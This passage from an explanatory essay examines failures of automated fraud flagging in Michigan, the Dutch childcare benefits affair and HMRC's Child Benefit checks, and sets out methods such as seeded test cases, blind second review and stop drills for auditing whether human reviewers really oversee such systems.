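In total the agency overturned 43,928 findings, according to SBAM, a small-business association. Some people had several cases, so the number wrongly accused was lower. Carr (2024), in *Case Over the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's Faulty Automated System Finally Settled*, puts it at about 40,000. Carr also repeats a widely quoted error rate of 93%, which comes from an earlier, partial review. Most of the people cleared had received money they were not entitled to, but had not meant to defraud anyone. The difference mattered because a fraud finding could add a large penalty. One claimant was billed $7,095 for benefits plus a penalty of $28,380.

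The errors came to light as claimants appealed, their lawyers found that the state had no evidence, and local reporters followed the story. Employees also told the director that the system was finding fraud too often, and the agency switched off automatic fraud decisions in August 2015. Federal officials ruled in November that the practice had broken their regulations. In February 2016, the state's auditor reported that judges had upheld only 8% of appealed fraud findings, according to FOX 17's *State audit shows unemployment agency’s computer failed* (2016). In 2024 a court approved a $20 million settlement for about 3,000 people.

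### The Dutch childcare benefits affair

The Dutch tax authority pays parents an advance towards childcare and checks later whether they were entitled to it. From 2013 it used a self-learning model to score applications for risk, and officials examined those with the highest scores. According to Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021), the officials received no explanation of why an application had scored highly. In 2020 the Dutch data protection authority found that using applicants' nationality in the risk scoring was discriminatory.

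Officials also had little freedom to respond in proportion to what they found. Under the authority's strict reading of the law, a missing document or a small unpaid contribution could require parents to repay the whole year's benefit, often tens of thousands of euros. The country's highest administrative court accepted this reading until October 2019. In March 2017 one of its own lawyers advised the authority that it had wronged a group of parents and should compensate them, but managers did not follow the advice.

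Early estimates put the number of wronged parents at about 26,000, and the government has since recognised many more. It is unclear how many of them the model picked out, because the authority also investigated whole childcare agencies and stopped payments to their customers.

A lawyer for some of the parents, the national ombudsman, journalists and two members of parliament uncovered the affair over several years. In December 2020 a parliamentary inquiry published *Ongekend onrecht* ("Unprecedented Injustice"), which found violations of basic principles of the rule of law. The government resigned the next month.

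### Child Benefit in the UK, 2025

HMRC, the British tax authority, pays Child Benefit to 6.9 million families, who normally lose it if they leave the country for more than eight weeks. In August 2025 HMRC began using Home Office travel records to find families who had left. This was ordinary data matching, not AI, but it followed the same sequence of flag, action and review as fraud monitoring.

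A 2024 pilot had also checked payroll tax records, which can show that a parent is still working in the UK. HMRC removed that check from the early stages for the full launch, according to Civil Service World's *HMRC reinstates 17,000 frozen Child Benefit cases after checks error*. Morning Star's *HMRC scheme that wrongly cut child benefits did not ‘adequately consider’ impact* (2026) reports that auditors linked the decision to a shortage of experienced staff. HMRC therefore stopped payments based on travel records alone, although its own tax records could have exposed many of the mistakes.

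The travel records included flights that people had booked but never taken, and they missed the return of families who flew home through the Republic of Ireland and crossed into Northern Ireland by land. The Detail's *‘Disastrous’ anti-fraud scheme that wrongly cut child benefits to resume* reported that HMRC had stopped payments to about 23,800 families, of whom about 13,700 (58%) were still entitled to them. About 9,600 were not, and 500 cases were still unresolved. HMRC could restore a payment, but only after the family had gone without it.

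The Detail's *Calls for inquiry as faulty Home Office data leaves thousands* reports that The Detail and the Guardian revealed the problem within weeks of the launch. One family received a letter about a trip to Portugal they had cancelled two years earlier because of illness. HMRC paused new enquiries in October and later apologised.

About 40% of these flags were right, compared with 7.4% at the invented bank under threshold A. But the bank's flags do less harm because a reviewer normally looks at the payment before the bank refuses it. The National Audit Office's *HMRC’s use of travel data to tackle fraud and error* (2026) gives HMRC's estimate that the scheme returned £14 for every £1 spent, against the £3 that the government usually expects. An auditor who looked only at that return would have missed the 13,700 families.

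### Why the override rate misleads

A common way to test whether reviewers have real authority is to count how often they overrule the machine. Ben Green (2021) notes in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* that official guidance encourages this by warning that decisions may count as solely automated if people agree with the algorithm too often. An override rate of zero is a bad sign when most flags are wrong, but a high rate does little to prove that the reviewers' authority is real.

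Under threshold A, the invented bank's monitor raises 2,160 alerts a day, of which 160 are fraud. The table compares the reviewers described in earlier sections with two hypothetical teams.

| Team | Flags overruled | Frauds refused | Genuine payments refused | Share of refusals that are wrong |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| The bank's reviewers | 92% | 112 | 60 | 35% |
| A team that refuses the same number at random | 92% | 13 | 159 | 93% |
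| A team that upholds 30% of flags, at best | 70% | 160 | 488 | 75% |

The first two teams have the same override rate, although one isn't reading the cases. The third team looks independent because it overrules the monitor 70% of the time, even though at least three in four of the flags it upholds are wrong. It upholds 648 flags, and only 160 payments are fraudulent. The share of wrong flags would be higher if the team also missed some of the fraud.

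If 95% of the monitor's flags were correct, good reviewers would seldom overrule it, so an auditor needs to know which flags were wrong and whether the reviewers overruled those.

### Planting cases with known answers

A seeded test provides that information. Suppose the bank prepares 60 wrong flags like the builder's payment described earlier, where the monitor's file looks suspicious but the customer's records show that the payment is genuine. Reviewers reverse 42 of them, or 70%. With so few cases, chance could have moved the result a good deal. The Wilson formula gives a range for the true rate:

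> (p + z²/2n ± z·√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) ÷ (1 + z²/n)

Here p is 0.7, n is 60, and z is 1.96 for a 95% interval. The interval is about 57% to 80%, so the reviewers may be missing anywhere from one in five wrong flags of this kind to more than two in five. If the bank had set a minimum of 60% beforehand, the result would be inconclusive. With 240 cases and the same 70%, the interval would narrow to about 64% to 75%.

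The 70% applies only to false alerts as convincing as the test cases. Reviewers clear 97% of all genuine payments that reach them, because most false alerts are easy to recognize. If 100 of the day's 2,000 false alerts were as hard as the test cases, reviewers would wrongly refuse about 30 of those customers, half of the 60 they wrongly refuse that day.

The bank also has to plant frauds. Otherwise a reviewer who cleared everything without looking would reverse all 60 wrong flags and get a perfect score.

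Testing the team with 60 planted cases takes only one reviewer's shift in total. Testing each of 36 reviewers to the same precision would take 36 shifts. A few planted cases per person can't show who is careless, so managers should not use them to judge individuals.

A small change to the test can show whether the monitor is causing the reviewers' mistakes. The bank gives each wrong flag to two randomly chosen reviewers, one who sees the monitor's score and file and one who sees only the records. If the first group reversed 42 of the 60 wrong flags and the second reversed 54, the gap would be 20 percentage points, with a 95% interval of roughly 6 to 34 when the two groups are treated as separate samples. Laux and Ruschemeier note that a single decision can rarely prove automation bias and that there is no standard test for it yet. Repeating this comparison every few months would give the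 bank better evidence than most courts are likely to see.

### Blind second review

Test cases contain only the mistakes their author thought of. A second reviewer can judge a sample of real alerts using the records, without seeing the monitor's score or the first reviewer's decision.

Two reviewers can agree on most cases by chance. The bank's reviewers clear about 92% of alerts, and two people who each cleared 92% at random would agree on 85% of cases, nearly always because both had cleared the payment. The bank can avoid this by drawing half of the sample from payments the first reviewer refused and half from payments the first reviewer cleared. A second reviewer who decided at random would then agree with the first only half the time.

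A sample of 30 refusals a day would contain about ten genuine payments. A sample of 30 clearances would contain less than one fraud on average, so victims' reports are a better way to find frauds that reviewers cleared. Two reviewers can make the same mistake if the records are wrong or incomplete, so a third person should phone a few of the customers in the sample, including some whose cases the reviewers agreed on.

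### Time per case and reversals on appeal

Laux and Ruschemeier suggest that experts could check decision times for signs of lapses in attention. Michigan's late-night batches show how useful those times can be. But only short times are strong evidence. A reviewer can't have read the records in four seconds. Six minutes doesn't show that the reviewer did read them, because five of those minutes may have been spent waiting for a page to load.

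Averages can also hide a staff shortage. If 18 reviewers decided all 2,160 alerts, none would expire, but each would get three minutes of review instead of six. The auditor should look at expired alerts and review times together, and count the decisions made too quickly for the reviewer to have opened even one record.

Appeals bring in evidence that the reviewer never had, and the person deciding them usually has no stake in the original decision. Michigan's judges upheld 8% of fraud findings but 21% of the agency's other decisions, which pointed to a problem specific to the fraud rules. The other 92% of fraud findings include cases that judges dismissed, modified or sent back to the agency, so the people in them were not necessarily innocent.

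A low appeal rate does not show that decisions are correct. In Michigan, people appealed only about 7% of the fraud findings from the period, and the agency later reversed 70% of the findings that nobody had appealed. Many claimants learned of the accusation only after the deadline to appeal had passed. A bank should therefore track how many customers challenge a refusal and how many succeed, and re-examine a random sample of unchallenged refusals.

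### Practising a stop

The bank can use a drill to find out whether anyone could halt a faulty monitor, which reviewing single cases can't show. On a day that few people know in advance, the auditor tells the manager on duty that a faulty update is refusing payments to the tax office. The manager has to stop automatic refusals, and the auditor records who had to give permission and how long it took for the refusals to stop. If the fault refused 50 payments a minute, 200 payments would be refused if stopping it took four minutes, and 3,000 if it took an hour.

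The drill should include a night or a weekend, when the only person with the right password may be unavailable. It should also check whether the effects of earlier decisions continue after the system is stopped. Michigan switched off automatic fraud decisions in August 2015, but the state kept taking one claimant's wages and tax refunds until July 2016. At a bank, stopping the monitor might leave customers' accounts suspended, or release thousands of suspicious payments that were on hold.

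The bank can run most of the drill on a copy of the system fed with old payments. But this doesn't test the real switch, so the bank should also stop automatic refusals on the live system for a minute or two, with reviewers ready to take the extra cases.

### Gaming the tests and protecting customers

Reviewers soon learn to recognise a test if the invented customer has no history before last month or always has the same kind of excuse. They then take more care over tests than over real alerts. The auditor can detect this by comparing review times. If reviewers average nine minutes on tests and five on real alerts of similar difficulty, they probably know which is which. Old cases with changed names and dates are harder to recognise as tests than invented ones. The bank should spread them over all shifts and use each only once.

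Managers have more to gain from a good result than reviewers do, and they can influence it by choosing easy cases, scheduling the test for a quiet morning or warning the team. Someone outside the fraud department should therefore choose the cases and keep the correct answers. A target for overrides would be worse than no target, since reviewers could meet it by overruling flags at random.

Planting a wrong flag on a real payment would delay a customer, so every test should use a copy with no connection to the payment system. A good reviewer may want to phone the customer, so the test file can list a number that the audit team answers. The bank also has to make sure that no test leads to a suspicious activity report, and remove the test answers from the monitor's training data.

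Planted test cases take up reviewers' time that real customers need, so they should never displace urgent alerts. Sixty in one day would push 60 real alerts down the queue, while two a day for a month would cause little delay.

### Can oversight rules make bad systems acceptable?

Green argues that requiring a human reviewer can do harm. Green surveys 41 laws, guidelines and other documents on human oversight of government algorithms. These documents assume that people can correct an algorithm's mistakes, but most of the research Green reviews suggests that people can't do this reliably and tend to make a decision worse when they overrule the algorithm.

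The promise of a reviewer can still persuade the public to accept an algorithm it would otherwise have rejected. When the algorithm fails, the agency can blame the reviewer, as in Elish's account of crumple zones. In Green's example, police in Detroit wrongly arrested a Black man after facial recognition software misidentified him. The software companies and the police chief blamed the investigators, although the chief had said the system was wrong 96% of the time. Better reviewers would not fully solve this problem, because some uses of an algorithm would be unjust even if it made no mistakes, and effective review would make those uses harder to oppose.

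Green would let agencies use algorithms with human oversight, but everyone would assume that the oversight did not work until the agency proved otherwise. Before adopting an algorithm, the agency would have to explain in writing why it suits the decision and give evidence that people can oversee it. The evidence would come from experiments, first with ordinary volunteers and then with the staff who would use the system, and monitoring would continue after launch. The public or an elected body would have to approve the plan.

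Sterz and colleagues are less pessimistic. They call the evidence mixed, cite cases in which operators caught a system's errors, and ask what conditions made that possible. The child-welfare workers who noticed faulty risk scores are another example. Green accepts that we don't yet know how far better training and design could improve oversight, but doubts they could remove the problem. So the disagreement is mostly about who has to produce the evidence. Green's position is stronger, because the agency chooses the system and can test it, while the people the agency accuses cannot.

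Green also argues that an agency should improve or stop using an algorithm that needs frequent overrides. This is convincing for a system that recommends prison sentences, but less so for fraud alerts. The invented bank's reviewers overrule 92% of flags because fraud is rare, but the monitor still helps by narrowing a million payments to about two thousand worth checking. Green's argument is much stronger when the flag itself has consequences, as it did when HMRC stopped families' payments.

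The British case also shows a weakness in testing before adoption. HMRC ran a pilot and judged it a success, but then launched a different process without the payroll check. Approval should therefore cover only the process the organisation tested, including the staffing and the order of the steps, and removing a check should require a new test.

A private bank has no voters to approve its plans, and publishing the details of its monitor would help criminals. Its board and its regulator could instead review the test results and decide whether to approve the plans. European law may already support such testing for high-risk systems. Laux and Ruschemeier argue that because the AI Act requires oversight to be effective, telling reviewers about automation bias isn't enough without checking whether the warning works.

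Fraud continues during testing, so the bank can let the monitor raise alerts for people to decide on, and postpone only the automatic refusals and suspensions until it has gathered evidence. It should set the pass marks before the first test, because a manager who has already seen a 70% result will find it easy to decide that 70% is enough. It should also decide in advance what happens if reviewers fall short, such as switching off automatic suspensions until they pass a repeat test.
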